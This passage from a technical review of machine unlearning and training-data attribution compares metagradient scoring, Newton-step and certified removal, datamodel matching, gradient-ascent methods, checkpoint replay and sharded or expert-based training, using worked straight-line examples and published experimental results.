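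| Model | Step size | Plain descent assumed | AdamW-influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small fully connected network, handwritten digits | 0.001 | 0.075 | 0.205 |
| Same | 0.00001 | 0.715 | 0.786 |
| Convolutional network, handwritten digits | 0.001 | 0.015 | 0.090 |
| Same | 0.00001 | 0.526 | 0.791 |
| GPT-2, Wikipedia text | 0.0001 | 0.372 | 0.734 |
| Same | 0.00001 | 0.480 | 0.842 |
| Llama 3.2-1B, instructions | 0.000006 | 0.156 | 0.276 |
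| Same | 0.0000005 | 0.330 | 0.665 |

The correction helped in every case. For both language models, it raised the correlation by roughly 75% to 100%. The largest relative gain was 500%, for the convolutional network at the largest step size, but the corrected score was still only 0.090.

Most of the remaining error came from assuming that an example's effect is linear. This approximation gets worse with larger steps, and the errors accumulate over the rest of the run, so an example used near the end of training is easier to score than one used near the start. Deng and colleagues also derived a way to estimate the error in each example's score without retraining. In four tests on small image models, the estimate's rank correlation with the measured error was between 0.83 and 0.89, so a developer could use it to see which scores to distrust.

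They found the same pattern when they used attribution to choose training data during a run. Looking more steps ahead captures more of an example's later effects but adds more error. On handwritten digits, the best horizon they tried was 5 steps at a step size of 0.01, 10 steps at 0.001 and 25 steps at 0.0001. The largest model they tested had about 1 billion parameters, and they did not test MAGIC. MAGIC avoids the optimizer mismatch because it differentiates the actual training updates, but it also uses a linear approximation to predict the effect of removing data.

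### Why scores explode over a full training run

Lee and colleagues, who found MAGIC close to chance over a full run, trained language models with 86 million and 152 million parameters on web text and synthetic arithmetic. The arithmetic came in four families:

- Worked examples set out a problem and its intermediate results in the format of the final test.
- Primitive facts gave single operations, such as 88 × 2 = 176.
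- Verbal procedures described the calculation in sentences.
- Code traces wrote it as lines of a program.

The training data included problems that multiply and then add, but none that add and then multiply. The test had 200 add-then-multiply problems. Models trained without arithmetic solved none of them, while the 152-million-parameter model solved all 200 after a third of its training. Because the researchers generated the arithmetic problems, they knew which family each one belonged to.

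When MAGIC was run on an 86-million-parameter model over all 30,518 training steps, the metagradient grew by 0.4% to 0.5% with each step backward until the numbers became too large for the computer to represent. Of the scores for blocks of training text, 44.7% were infinite or undefined.

The point of overflow follows from compound growth. The largest number in the standard 32-bit format is about 3.4 × 10³⁸, whose natural logarithm is 88.7. A metagradient of size 1 that grows by a rate r per step reaches this limit after

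88.7 / ln(1 + r)

steps. At 0.5%, this takes about 17,800 steps, and at 0.4%, about 22,200. Since the calculation runs backward, the text from the beginning of training loses its scores first.

The growth also creates a problem that a larger number format wouldn't fix. Later steps magnify the effect of an earlier change, whereas in the earlier straight-line run each later step shrank it, multiplying it by 0.6 or 0.9. Over 30,518 steps, growth at these rates would multiply a change by between 10⁵³ and 10⁶⁶. No real change in the model's weights gets that large, so the slope can be exact for an extremely small change in a data weight and still be useless for predicting the effect of changing that weight from 1 to 0.

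Lee and colleagues tried clipping the metagradient (limiting its size) at every step. This removed the infinite scores without changing the trained model. The clipped scores reached an LDS of 0.217 for one seed and 0.168 for another. Neither result was statistically distinguishable from chance, but each test used only 12 retrained subsets, so the tests don't rule out a weak relationship. They also tried adding a damping term to the optimizer during training, but at the stronger settings the model failed to learn the arithmetic.

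### Accurate scores over short stretches

To measure MAGIC's accuracy over short stretches, Lee and colleagues took four checkpoints of the 152-million-parameter model, trained each for 100 more steps on new text, and scored only the text in those steps. They then removed a random 1% of that text, retrained from the checkpoint, and repeated this 48 times for each stretch:

| Test problems solved at the start | Median LDS | Range over eight questions |
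|---|---|---|
| 0 of 200 | 0.991 | 0.980–0.995 |
| 17 of 200 | 0.863 | 0.777–0.960 |
| 89 of 200 | 0.992 | 0.983–0.996 |
| 174 of 200 | 0.991 | 0.985–0.994 |

Comparing gradients at a single checkpoint scored only 0.13 and 0.21 on the two windows tested from these models. Its estimates looked plausible because they marked arithmetic as helpful and web text as harmful, but they had little relation to the results of retraining.

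Metagradients can stay accurate for only a very short stretch of training. With batches of 256 blocks, the 86-million-parameter model scored between 0.57 and 0.94 over 100 steps, 0.28 over 200, and −0.08 over 400. Even at 0.5% growth per step, 400 steps would multiply the metagradient by only about seven, so accuracy fell long before the numbers could overflow. Larger batches seemed to help, but the researchers usually changed the batch size and the number of steps together, so they could not separate the two effects.

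Splitting a full run into hundreds of short stretches wouldn't give scores for the finished model, because each score predicts the loss at the end of its own stretch, and later training can strengthen, weaken or reverse the text's effect. The developer could use such scores to inspect a short fine-tuning run, or to find which text was changing the model at a chosen point in pretraining. The check also takes relatively little compute, because 48 retrainings of 100 steps each add up to 4,800 steps, compared with 91,553 for the model's full training.

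### Patterns that carry over to another run

The rankings of individual blocks barely carried over to another seed, and they did no better when Lee and colleagues kept the same blocks and changed only the batch size, optimizer or damping. This makes it harder for a developer to score a small or short run and use the ranking elsewhere. Small proxy models are also of limited use, because a ranking that doesn't carry over to a new seed is unlikely to carry over to a different model size.

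The mix of families among the most influential blocks did carry over. In the first of the four stretches, worked examples appeared among the most helpful 5% of blocks at 2.83 times their proportionate share, primitive facts at 2.13 times, and web text at only 0.22 times. But worked examples and primitive facts were almost as common among the most harmful 5%. Individual blocks from these families moved the loss strongly in both directions, so the counts show which families the model was sensitive to, but not whether a family helped overall.

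To measure that, the researchers deleted whole families. They started from the checkpoint that solved 17 problems, removed 3,200 of 25,600 blocks, and trained for eight passes over the rest with three seeds. The table gives the average number of test problems solved:

| Text removed | Problems solved, out of 200 |
|---|---|
| Random blocks | 148 |
| Worked examples | 0 |
| Primitive facts | 126 |
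| Code traces | 139 |
| Verbal procedures | 143.7 |
| Web text | 163 |

Across the four arithmetic families, deleting a family did more damage when it made up a larger share of the most helpful blocks. This ordering would occur by chance once in 24 times, so the evidence is encouraging but modest. Worked examples also shared the test's format, which gave them an advantage. The gain from deleting web text is hard to interpret because the deletion raised arithmetic's share of the training text from half to 57%.

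Attribution scores for a short stretch of training also leave out the contribution of earlier data. In another experiment, Lee and colleagues trained one 86-million-parameter model on web text and another on computer code, with no arithmetic in either, and then gave both the same 800 steps of arithmetic. The code-trained model solved 130 of the 200 test problems, and the web-trained model solved 26. MAGIC predicted the results of retraining almost perfectly within the arithmetic phase, with an LDS of 0.995 and 0.996 for the two models. But MAGIC's attribution scores covered only the arithmetic text, so they could not measure how the earlier code training had helped the model learn arithmetic faster.

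## Adjusting the weights of a finished model

A developer who has settled on S and S′ can try to compute M′ by changing the weights of M. A natural starting point is Chen and colleagues' table J, which lists how every weight responds to a small change in each example's data weight. Let Δa be the list of changes the developer wants, with −1 for each example in S, +1 for each example in S′ and 0 for everything else. To first order, the altered weights are

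θ_M′ ≈ θ_M + J Δa

For a model with 8 billion parameters and a corpus of a billion documents, J has 8 × 10¹⁸ entries. The developer needs only the product J Δa, which has one entry per weight.

### One forward pass per request

Forward-mode differentiation computes this product without building J. It repeats the training run and carries one extra number beside each weight, which records how that weight would shift as the data move toward T′. Take the reverse-order run on the straight line, which visited (3, 7), then (2, 3), then (1, 2), and suppose the developer wants to remove the first two of these points:

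| After the step on | Slope in the original run | Shift carried along |
|---|---|---|
| (3, 7) | 2.1 | −2.1 |
| (2, 3) | 1.86 | −1.02 |
| (1, 2) | 1.874 | −0.918 |

The step on (2, 3) multiplies the earlier shift by 0.6, which gives −1.26. Removing that step's own push of −0.24 adds 0.24 back. The last step multiplies the total by 0.9. The predicted slope is 1.874 − 0.918 = 0.956, the same value that MAGIC's backward pass gives. For a network, the two passes have different uses:

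| | Backward pass | Forward pass |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen before the pass | One question | One change to the data |
| Result | The influence of every example on that question | The shift in every weight |
| Reusable for | Any S, on the same question | Any question, for the same S and S′ |

A forward pass also needs less memory, because it doesn't have to recover earlier states of training. But it repeats the whole run with extra arithmetic at every step, so it takes more compute than training once. For a single request, retraining on T′ is therefore better, because it takes less compute and gives the exact answer.

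Forward passes become useful if the developer can run them before any request arrives, and *How to sketch a learning algorithm* (Gunn, 2026) proposes a way to do this for removals. The developer draws k random lists of changes to the data weights, with an entry for every training example, and runs a forward pass for each list. When a request arrives to remove a set of examples S, the developer measures how much each list overlaps with S and combines the stored results in proportion to the overlaps. The random error shrinks as k grows, but halving it takes four times as many passes.

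Gunn's passes also carry higher-order terms. If z is the share of (3, 7) and (2, 3) that the developer removes, the slope at the end of the three-step run is

1.874 − 0.918z − 0.756z²

An ordinary forward pass computes only the first two terms. Adding the third makes the prediction at z = 1 equal to 0.2, exactly the value that a training run with only (1, 2) ends at. The third term captures the interaction between the two points, which MAGIC leaves out.

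Gunn tested the method on microgpt, a minimal language model, trained for 1,000 steps on a list of names, with a few changes to make training smoother. He removed all 18 names containing the letter "x" and predicted the model's loss on the name "max". With 500 random lists, the higher-order predictions were more accurate than the first-order one. This is a proof of concept on a tiny model. The method relies on the higher-order terms shrinking quickly, and Gunn did not test whether they still do in larger models with more data.

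The compute and storage requirements are also very large. For an error factor of 0.1 and a 5% chance of failure, the formulas in Gunn's proof require about 61,000 passes. Even 500 passes with terms up to the third order would require storing about 1,500 times as many numbers as the model has weights.

The method predicts the answer to any question the developer asks later by running the question through all the stored results, but it does not return M′. Gunn warns that computing approximate weights first and then asking the question may be inaccurate, because a small error in the weights can cause a large error in the output. The random lists cover only examples that exist when the passes run, so a correction written afterwards would need new lists.

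### The Newton step and certified removal

If training reached a minimum of the loss, the developer may be able to ignore the training path and ask only where the minimum moves. Let g′ be the gradient of the total loss on T′, measured at the weights of M, and let H′ be the Hessian of that loss. The Newton step is

θ_M′ = θ_M − H′⁻¹ g′

The gradients of the examples in T sum to zero at a minimum, so g′ depends only on S and S′. The influence formula uses the curvature of the loss on T, whereas the Newton step uses the curvature on T′. For the straight line without (3, 7), g′ is 33/7 and H′ is 2 × 5 = 10. The step lowers w by 0.471, from 2.071 to 1.6, which is the exact answer. The influence formula divided by 28 instead and gave 1.903. *A Review on Machine Unlearning* (2024) notes that the Newton step is exact whenever the loss is quadratic, as it is here.

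For other losses, the step lands near the new minimum and leaves a small gradient, which could still contain information about the removed example. In *Certified Data Removal from Machine Learning Models*, Guo, Goldstein and colleagues (2019) add random noise to the loss during the original training to hide this information. For linear classifiers with a strongly convex loss, they prove a guarantee in terms of ε and δ. Its strength depends on the accuracy of the step and the amount of noise.

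Strong convexity means that the loss curves upward by at least a fixed amount λ in every direction. If the gradient at the current weights has length r, the weights are within r/λ of the minimum. With r = 0.001 and λ = 0.1, the distance is at most 0.01. The developer can compute this bound without knowing where the minimum is, and so without retraining.

The proof fails for a loss with several minima. For example, (w² − 1)² is lowest at both w = 1 and w = −1. The gradient is zero at each, so a model at w = 1 passes this test even if retraining would end at w = −1. The gradient is also zero at w = 0, the peak between them. Likewise, a small gradient in a deep network doesn't show that the weights are close to those of the retrained reference.

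*Do Influence-Derived Data Perturbations Enable Machine Unlearning?* (2026) states the extra assumption behind its formula for the weight change, which is that the retrained model lies in the same local basin as M. This assumption can be false. *Do unlearning algorithms learn the right features?* (2026) constructs a small model in which the effects of different training examples cancel, so one part of the model never changes during training on T. Deleting some examples breaks the cancellation, and retraining then changes that part.

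Compute is another obstacle, because the number of operations needed to invert the Hessian grows with the cube of the number of parameters, from about a billion for 1,000 parameters to about 5 × 10²⁹ for 8 billion. *Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era* (2026) uses the Gauss–Newton matrix to derive a similar step for language models, assuming the model has fully converged. Approximations of this kind describe a model that stays close to M, as Bae and colleagues found for influence functions, and such a model may be far from one trained from scratch.

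The guarantee is still useful if the data that may need removal are used to train only a linear final layer on top of a network trained without them. For instance, a hospital could use a general language model to turn each patient record into a list of numbers, then train the final layer on those numbers.

### Fine-tuning toward the predicted outputs

The developer can also try to match the outputs of the retrained reference without working out its weights. Georgiev and colleagues designed datamodel matching, a method of this kind, to solve what they call the missing targets problem. Many removal methods raise the loss on S, but the developer doesn't know when to stop. The right loss for each example is the one a retrained model would have, which may be barely higher than M's if T′ contains similar examples. When they measured an earlier method, different images reached the right loss at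 different times and then overshot it.

Datamodel matching predicts these targets and then trains toward them:

1. Take all of S and a small random sample of the remaining examples.
2. For each of these examples, start with M's output and subtract the attribution scores of the examples in S. This predicts the output of the retrained reference.
3. Fine-tune M to reduce the squared difference between its outputs and the predictions.

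The earlier objection to attribution was that a limited set of predicted outputs doesn't determine a whole model. Datamodel matching works only if fine-tuning on those outputs also makes the model's other outputs match those of a retrained model. Georgiev and colleagues first tested this using real outputs from retrained models as targets, with image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10 and on a subset of ImageNet. On CIFAR-10, fine-tuning on a sample of about 4% of the training set was enough to match the outputs on most other images. The fine-tuning took less than 5% of the compute of a full retraining, while partial retraining needed more than 60% to match the reference equally well on S.

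Replacing the real outputs with predictions worked nearly as well. Measured by KLoM, the resulting models were close to retrained ones, and closer than those produced by any earlier gradient-based method in the comparison. Several of those methods often did worse than leaving M unchanged. The match was weakest on some of the remaining training images. Georgiev and colleagues suspect that the fine-tuning undid some of the original run's overfitting, which a retrained model would have kept.

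A simpler experiment shows why the sample must include S. A linear model with 400 parameters was fitted to 100 examples, and five were then removed. Less than 0.01% of the necessary weight change lay in directions that fitting the remaining examples could affect. Training on those examples alone therefore made little progress, unless a strong penalty on large weights pulled the weights toward zero in the other directions.

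The 5% figure leaves out the compute needed for attribution. Georgiev and colleagues fitted their datamodels to between 1,000 and 40,000 trained models. They treat this as one-time compute spread over many requests, but a developer who trains 10,000 full-size models needs more than 10,000 requests before the method saves any compute. Attribution scores from TRAK took a thousandth as much compute and gave matches that were worse than the datamodels' but better than those of earlier methods. Georgiev and colleagues tested only one removal request at a time, and suggest that the datamodels may need recalibrating after several.

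A matched model also reproduces the errors in its targets. If the targets for the straight line without (3, 7) come from the first-order prediction, fine-tuning ends at w = 1.903, and further fine-tuning cannot bring the slope closer to the retrained value of 1.6.

The method is harder to apply to language models because they have many more outputs. An image classifier for CIFAR-10 gives ten scores per image. A language model that chooses among 100,000 tokens gives 50 million scores for a 500-token page, and each score needs its own attribution. Georgiev and colleagues acknowledge that extending the method directly would take too much compute. The developer could predict only the probability of the correct token at each position and use those predictions as targets, but they wouldn't determine how the model should divide the remaining probability among the wrong tokens.

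### Using only the gradients on S

Most practical removal methods for language models use far less information. Gradient ascent reverses ordinary training by raising the loss on S. Negative preference optimization (NPO) does the same but reduces each example's weight in the update as the example becomes less likely. With NPO's strength setting at 1, that weight falls to about 2% of its original size once an example is a hundredth as likely as it was under M. SimNPO is a version of NPO that doesn't compare the model with M. All three can run on S alone, so the compute they need doesn't depend on the size of T.

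Yu, He and colleagues, in *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning*, call such methods local and show why they cannot work for every training history. The straight line gives the idea. Its two training orders ended at slopes of 2.172 and 1.874. Gradient ascent on (3, 7), with the same step size of 0.05, replaces w with 1.9w − 2.1 at every step:

| Ascent steps | Given order | Reverse order | Gap |
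|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.172 | 1.874 | 0.298 |
| 1 | 2.027 | 1.461 | 0.566 |
| 2 | 1.751 | 0.675 | 1.076 |
| 3 | 1.227 | −0.817 | 2.044 |
| 4 | 0.231 | −3.653 | 3.884 |

Training without (3, 7) gives 0.72 in the given order and 0.74 in the reverse order. Two steps of ascent bring the reverse-order model fairly close to its target, but the given-order model is still far from its target. By the time the given-order model reaches its target, between steps three and four, the reverse-order model has a negative slope. Someone who has only the weights and (3, 7) can't tell which number of steps is right.

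The theorem covers linear models with more parameters than examples, trained in two stages. One model first fits data set A and then data set B, with a penalty that keeps it close to its weights after the first stage. Another model trains on B and then A. Both then undergo gradient ascent on the same S. If X holds the inputs of the b examples in S, one per row, and D₀ is the difference between the two models' weights before ascent, the difference after t steps is

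D_t = (I + (2η/b) XᵀX)ᵗ D₀

where I is the identity matrix, which leaves a list of numbers unchanged. Directions unrelated to S keep their original difference. In directions that the inputs of S span, the difference grows exponentially, and so eventually does the distance between the models' predictions on a sufficiently large test set. Once this squared distance exceeds four times the tolerance for retrain equivalence, the two models can't both be within tolerance of the same retrained reference.

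Giving each model its own reference, retrained in that model's order of stages, would only delay the failure, because the distance between the two references is fixed while the distance between the models keeps growing. But the theorem doesn't show that a few steps of ascent must fail, and it doesn't cover NPO or SimNPO.

Yu and colleagues therefore ran experiments on five language models with between 1 and 14 billion parameters. They fine-tuned four copies of each on the same four data sets: general instructions, facts about invented authors, mathematics problems and refusals of unsafe requests. The refusals came first, second, third or last, and the other three kept their order. Then they applied the same removal procedure to the refusal data. The table shows how far the average log-probability of refusing fell under gradient ascent, so a larger number means more forgetting:

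| Position of refusals | Llama 3.2 1B | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 2 13B | Qwen2.5 1.5B | Qwen2.5 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 7.89 | 14.85 | 0.48 | 5.33 | 0.12 |
| Second | 5.34 | 7.20 | 0.33 | 10.08 | 1.37 |
| Third | 6.35 | 8.22 | 0.62 | 8.14 | 2.70 |
| Last | 0.18 | 2.92 | 0.15 | 0.55 | −0.86 |

Each column compares models that saw the same data. The largest model became more likely to refuse when the refusals had come last. Forgetting was slowest for data in the last position in 13 of the 15 combinations of model and the three removal methods. Side effects also depended on the order. For each of the two largest models, the change in math accuracy differed by more than 20 percentage points between orders. Some copies of the smaller Llama models gave nearly identical answers before removal but diverged within a few steps of removal, so testing M's outputs beforehand wouldn't reveal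 the problem.

In another experiment, the researchers trained a model with 3 billion parameters on two phrasings of each unsafe answer and a refusal, in six different orders. They then removed one phrasing. The other phrasing survived in four of the orders and also became unlikely in the remaining two. A developer who removes one wording of a patient's diagnosis could therefore leave another available, depending on the order in which the model learned them, which the developer may not know.

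None of these experiments includes a retrained reference, so they show that the same procedure gives different results for different training orders, but not how far each result is from the right one. Yu and colleagues also exclude from their claim methods that use the remaining data, methods that prepare for removal during training, and certified methods with stronger assumptions or more access to the model or data. Datamodel matching uses the remaining data, and a forward pass repeats the recorded training path, so their result doesn't rule out either method. But using the remaining data takes some of the compute that local methods save, and Yu and colleagues expect methods to need more of this data when the training set is more varied.

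### Locating the parameters first

Changing fewer weights might reduce the side effects of removal, if the developer knew which ones to change. The usual approach is to look for the parameters that store a piece of knowledge and edit only those. An ordinary model has no independent record of where the knowledge is stored, so nobody can check whether the search found the right parameters.

In *LACUNA*, Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by choosing the location in advance. They randomly selected 1,200 fictional people from PANORAMA, an existing data set of synthetic personal details, divided them into six groups, and continued training two language models, with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters. Using a technique called gradient routing, they let text about each group update only that group's own randomly chosen 5% of the eligible weights. Ordinary text updated all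 the weights. They then tested whether several removal methods could delete the details of people in three groups while keeping those of people in the other three.

The score for how precisely a method targeted the right weights is the probability that it changed a random weight from the three target groups' share more than a random weight from elsewhere, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. For email addresses in the smaller model, SimNPO scored 0.515, and neither of the two methods that search for a location first did better. Yet SimNPO suppressed the addresses almost completely. Suppressing information in a model's outputs therefore doesn't show that a method changed the weights where the information was stored.

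The researchers also gave the true location to a simple method that combines gradient ascent on the unwanted details with ordinary training on the others. It scored 0.915 and suppressed the addresses about as well as SimNPO, while damaging the model's general abilities less. To see whether the addresses would return, the researchers fine-tuned each altered model on details of other people and then prompted it up to 200 times per person. The method given the true location leaked the fewest addresses, but SimNPO resisted this attack equally well for phone numbers and driver's licences.

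Knowing the location clearly helped in these models, but Boglioni and colleagues had confined the knowledge to a known set of weights. Ordinary training lets each example update almost any weight, and they acknowledge that the resulting memories may not be very localized. They cite a 2024 finding by another group that the neurons a search identifies for one memorized passage are largely the same as those for other passages, so removing them would damage other memories too.

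Finding where a model uses a fact also doesn't show where an edit will work. Boglioni and colleagues cite *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) among studies that found no causal link between an edit's success and whether it changed the parameters a search had selected. For example, if a tiny network multiplies its input by u and then by v, changing either number can produce the desired output, regardless of which one the training data had altered. But in an earlier result, from *Mechanistic Unlearning*, edits aimed at the part of the network that looks up facts were harder to reverse. The choice of location can therefore matter, but a developer should judge a location by the results of editing there.

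A location found at one stage of training may also be out of date at the next. In *Navigating by Old Maps*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned two language models with 7 and 8 billion parameters and tracked which components mattered for each task. The important components shifted during fine-tuning, even for a task on which the model was already more than 85% accurate. Attention components, which move information between tokens, shifted much more than the layers that earlier work associates with factual knowledge. Facts may therefore be easier to target than skills, but the developer should still repeat the search for the relevant components after each stage of training.

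Even a perfect search for the weights to change would not determine what values they would have in a retrained model. Gradient ascent on exactly the right weights can still change them too much.

### Replacing one statement with another

To fix the wrong dose, the developer has to add the corrected pages as well as remove the old ones. Fine-tuning M on the corrected pages gives a model that trained on T and then on S′. This is not the same as training on T′, because the model has still trained on the old pages.

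In the given-order run on the straight line, M has a slope of 2.172. One more step of the same size, on the corrected point (3, 5), brings it to 1.717, but a run with (3, 5) in place of (3, 7) ends at 1.572. The step on (3, 7) raised the slope, and the correction only partly reversed it. Repeating the step on (3, 5) doesn't reach 1.572 either, because the slope approaches 5/3 (about 1.667), which fits the corrected point exactly and ignores the other two. Mixing in the remaining data would prevent that, and for the straight line, enough training on all of T′ would reach the right answer. For a deep network, that training would need much of the compute of retraining and could still settle at a different minimum.

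Fact editing is more targeted. AlphaEdit, one of the methods that Boglioni and colleagues tested, treats certain weight tables as a memory that takes in a list of numbers representing the subject and the question and returns a list representing the answer. It changes the table so that the chosen input gives a new answer, and restricts the change so that protected inputs keep their old answers.

Suppose the table has a single row, (50, 20), and the model multiplies each entry by the matching entry of the input and adds the results. The input (1, 1) stands for the drug and gives a dose of 70 milligrams, but the correct dose is 7. The protected input (1, 0) must still give 50, so the first entry can't change. Changing the row to (50, −43) corrects the dose and preserves the protected output, but it also changes the output for the unprotected input (0, 1) from 20 to −43. An editor working on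 a real model protects far more inputs, but the outputs for any others can still change.

An edited model can also differ from a retrained one in what it learned about related facts. The corrected pages may explain how the dose depends on body weight or which symptoms suggest an overdose. Training on T′ would also change the model's answers to questions about these topics, whereas an edit enforces only the statement the developer wrote.

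The edited model may be more accurate than a retrained one. If S includes only some of the pages with the wrong dose, T′ still contains the error, and a model trained on T′ may repeat it, as models did with the planted errors in Jiao and colleagues' experiment. A successful edit would make the model give the right dose regardless of how many bad pages remain. This is better for patients, but a researcher can't use the edited model to find out whether correcting the pages in S would have been enough.

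## Keeping data in parts that can be retrained or deleted

Removing training data takes far less work if the developer plans before training to limit what each example can affect, instead of correcting the finished weights. The developer can record the run well enough to restart it partway through, train separate models on separate data, or keep some of the data out of the weights altogether. *Unlearning in LLMs* (2026), a survey, calls methods that depend on checkpoints or divided data impractical once a developer has trained and deployed the model.

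### Restarting from a checkpoint

When the straight line was trained on the points in the given order, (3, 7) came last, and the slope just before that step was 0.72. A developer who saved this slope can remove (3, 7) by going back to it. In the reverse order, (3, 7) came first, so the developer would have to repeat both later steps.

If S contains s examples scattered at random through a single pass over the data, the earliest one falls, on average, 1/(s + 1) of the way in, and all training before that point can be kept. Removing one example therefore saves half the run on average, removing nine saves 10%, and removing 3,000 saves about 0.03%. Training for several passes reduces the saving, because every example already appears in the first pass. With five passes, removing nine examples saves only 2%. Replay saves much of the run only when S comes late in training, for instance in a small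 curated set added at the end.

Abdullah X (2025), in *Unlearning at Scale*, built a replay system for language models and tested whether it gives exact results. The original run has to leave behind:

- a 32-byte record for each small batch, with its random seed, learning rate, length, place in the sequence of optimizer steps, and codes for detecting errors;
- a list of the examples in each batch, in order;
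- checkpoints that include the optimizer's running averages as well as the weights;
- a description of the hardware and software, which the replay must match.

For a model with 2.8 billion parameters, the records and the list took up 4.1 megabytes, while one checkpoint took up 11.1 gigabytes. The list may be sensitive if an example's identifier reveals whose data it was.

During replay, a dummy text with a data weight of 0 fills each slot that S occupied. The loss must be a sum over the batch, because with an average, dropping one of four equally long examples would raise the share of each of the others from a quarter to a third. Replay also skips any step that has no examples left, because AdamW can change the model's weights even when the gradient is zero.

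Abdullah X tested this on continued training of three published models, the largest with 2.8 billion parameters. Each replay matched a separately run reference in every bit of the weights and the optimizer state. The replay and reference runs share most of their code, so a bug in that code could affect both without causing a mismatch. The tests used one graphics processor at a time and did not cover original pretraining or substitution.

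The savings varied widely, as the formula predicts. Removing a random 5% of the examples from the largest model took 3,136 seconds, compared with 3,183 for the original training run. For the smallest model, removing 1% of the examples from late in training required repeating only 41% of the steps.

An exact replay without the removed data can still fail a removal benchmark. TOFU, a set of 4,000 questions about invented authors, uses a statistical test to compare a model with a reference model that never trained on the removed authors. A p-value above 0.05 means that the test found no clear difference between them. An exact replay without 400 of the questions clearly failed, with a p-value of about 4 × 10⁻⁸. The cause may be a mismatched reference, since the benchmark's reference model came from a different training run and M scored almost the same as M′.

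### Splitting the data among separate models

Replay still has to repeat everything after the first affected step. Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2019), in *Machine Unlearning*, reduced the amount to repeat by training several models that never exchange information. Their method, SISA (sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated training), works as follows:

1. Divide T into shards, so that each example belongs to exactly one.
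2. Train a separate model on each shard.
3. Within a shard, train on one slice of the data first, then on two slices, and so on, saving the weights before adding each slice.
4. Answer a question by letting the models vote or by averaging their predictions.
5. To remove an example, go back to the weights saved before its slice and repeat the rest of that shard's training without it.

With m shards, a random removal misses any given shard with probability 1 − 1/m. After s random removals, the expected number of shards to retrain is

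m × (1 − (1 − 1/m)ˢ)

If ten removals fall at random across 20 equal shards, they affect about eight shards on average (20 × (1 − 0.95¹⁰)), so the developer retrains about 40% of the system. One removal requires retraining one shard, or 5% of the system, while 60 removals require retraining about 19 shards, or 95%.

Slicing saves only a modest share of the work of retraining a shard, because the later stages are the longest and almost every removal repeats them. Suppose a shard has four slices, so its stages train on one, two, three and four slices, for a total of ten units of work. Removing an example from the first slice means repeating all ten units. For the second, third and fourth slices, it means repeating nine, seven and four. The average is 7.5, a saving of a quarter, and with many slices the saving approaches a third.

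In 2019, Bourtoule and colleagues measured these results with 20 shards of 50 slices each:

| Task | Examples removed | Speed-up over full retraining | Accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase records | 8 | 4.63 times | Under 2 points |
| Photographs of house numbers | 18 | 2.45 times | Under 2 points |
| ImageNet | 39 | 1.36 times | 19.45 points |

The ImageNet figure is top-five accuracy, the share of images for which the right label is among the model's top five guesses. ImageNet has 1,000 classes, and splitting it 20 ways leaves each model about 64 images per class, too few to learn from. Starting every model from a network pretrained on ImageNet brought the accuracy loss down to about 4 points on a different task with 100 classes and ten shards. But SISA can't remove the pretraining data, because they are outside the scheme.

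SISA gives exactly the ensemble that SISA training on T′ would have given, which differs from a single model trained on all of T′. For example, if each of the three straight-line points is in its own shard, the separate slopes are 2, 1.5 and 2.333, and their average is 1.944. Removing (3, 7) leaves an average of 1.75, while a joint fit to the other two points gives 1.6. A developer who wants this guarantee has to commit to an ensemble as the final product from the start.

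### Versions for language models

An ensemble of 20 language models with 8 billion parameters each has 160 billion parameters, and all 20 models have to run to produce each token. *SoK* (2026) notes that more shards make each removal quicker but leave more models to maintain. *DP2Unlearning* (2025) adds that the ensemble's quality falls as its models become more different. Several later designs therefore share one pretrained model and separate only the fine-tuning data.

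*Towards Scalable Exact Machine Unlearning Using Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* (Basu Roy Chowdhury, Choromanski and colleagues, 2024) keeps SISA's shards but adds LoRA parameters to a different layer for each slice. It trains the LoRA parameters in the network's last layer on the first slice, then those in the layer before it on the first two slices, and so on. If there are three slices, the developer removes an example in the second by switching off the second and third sets of LoRA parameters, since both were trained on that slice.

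This needs no retraining, so the service can stay online. The resulting model is free of S, but it also loses slice 3 and the rest of slice 2, which a model trained on T′ would have kept. To limit the loss, the researchers train copies with the slices in different orders. If S falls in slice 1, a copy trained on slices 2, 3 and 1 in that order loses only slice 1.

Kuo, Setlur and colleagues (2025), in *Exact Unlearning of Finetuning Data via Model Merging at Scale*, avoid the ensemble by fine-tuning the pretrained model separately on each user's data, then adding up the weight changes to get one merged model. To remove a user, they repeat that user's fine-tuning and subtract the weight change, which requires the repeated run to reproduce the same weights. This is Cao and Yang's technique of subtracting from a stored sum, and it is exact because no user's fine-tuning depended on anyone else's.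 In a test with 500 users' tweets, removing all of them took 250 times less compute than retraining on pooled data.

Plain addition hurts accuracy when there are many users, but under some of the usual remedies, subtracting a user's change no longer gives the same result as merging without that user. Suppose three users change a weight by +0.3, −0.1 and −0.1, and the merging rule keeps only changes with the same sign as the total. The total is +0.1, so the rule keeps only the +0.3. If the first user leaves, subtracting their change gives 0, but merging the other two changes afresh gives −0.2 because the total is now negative.

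Kuo and colleagues fix a random direction for each weight before any training and let every user change the weight only in that direction. Each user also gets a mask, a list of the weights that the user's fine-tuning changed, which selects the relevant part of the merged model. The method improved accuracy by 5% to 80% over plain merging and kept removal exact. A mask takes 1/32 as much storage as the model, so masks for 500 users take about 16 times as much storage as the model.

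### Experts trained on separate datasets

FlexOlmo, a language model led by the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), extends separation to much larger bodies of text. It is a mixture of experts, a network in which some layers contain several alternative blocks, called experts, and a router chooses a few of them for each token. Shi, Bhagia and colleagues (2025), in *FlexOlmo*, describe how data owners can train experts without sharing their data:

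1. The developer trains a model with 7 billion parameters on a trillion tokens of public text.
2. Each owner copies this model, adds a second expert beside the public one, and trains only the new expert and its entry in the router. Everything else stays frozen.
3. The developer puts all the experts into one network and stacks their router entries.

The frozen public model gives the new experts a shared anchor, although they never train together. In a version with a public expert and three others, for math, code and educational text, the average test score fell from 46.7 to 38.8 when the experts trained without this anchor.

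The developer withdraws a dataset by deleting its expert and router entry. When Shi and colleagues withdrew the news expert, the model got worse at writing news and stayed about the same on unrelated tasks. But withdrawing data doesn't always remove the ability associated with it. The math expert alone scored 18.1 on coding tests, compared with 1.0 for the public model, so FlexOlmo might still write code without its code expert. That would be correct behaviour, because T′ still contains the math data.

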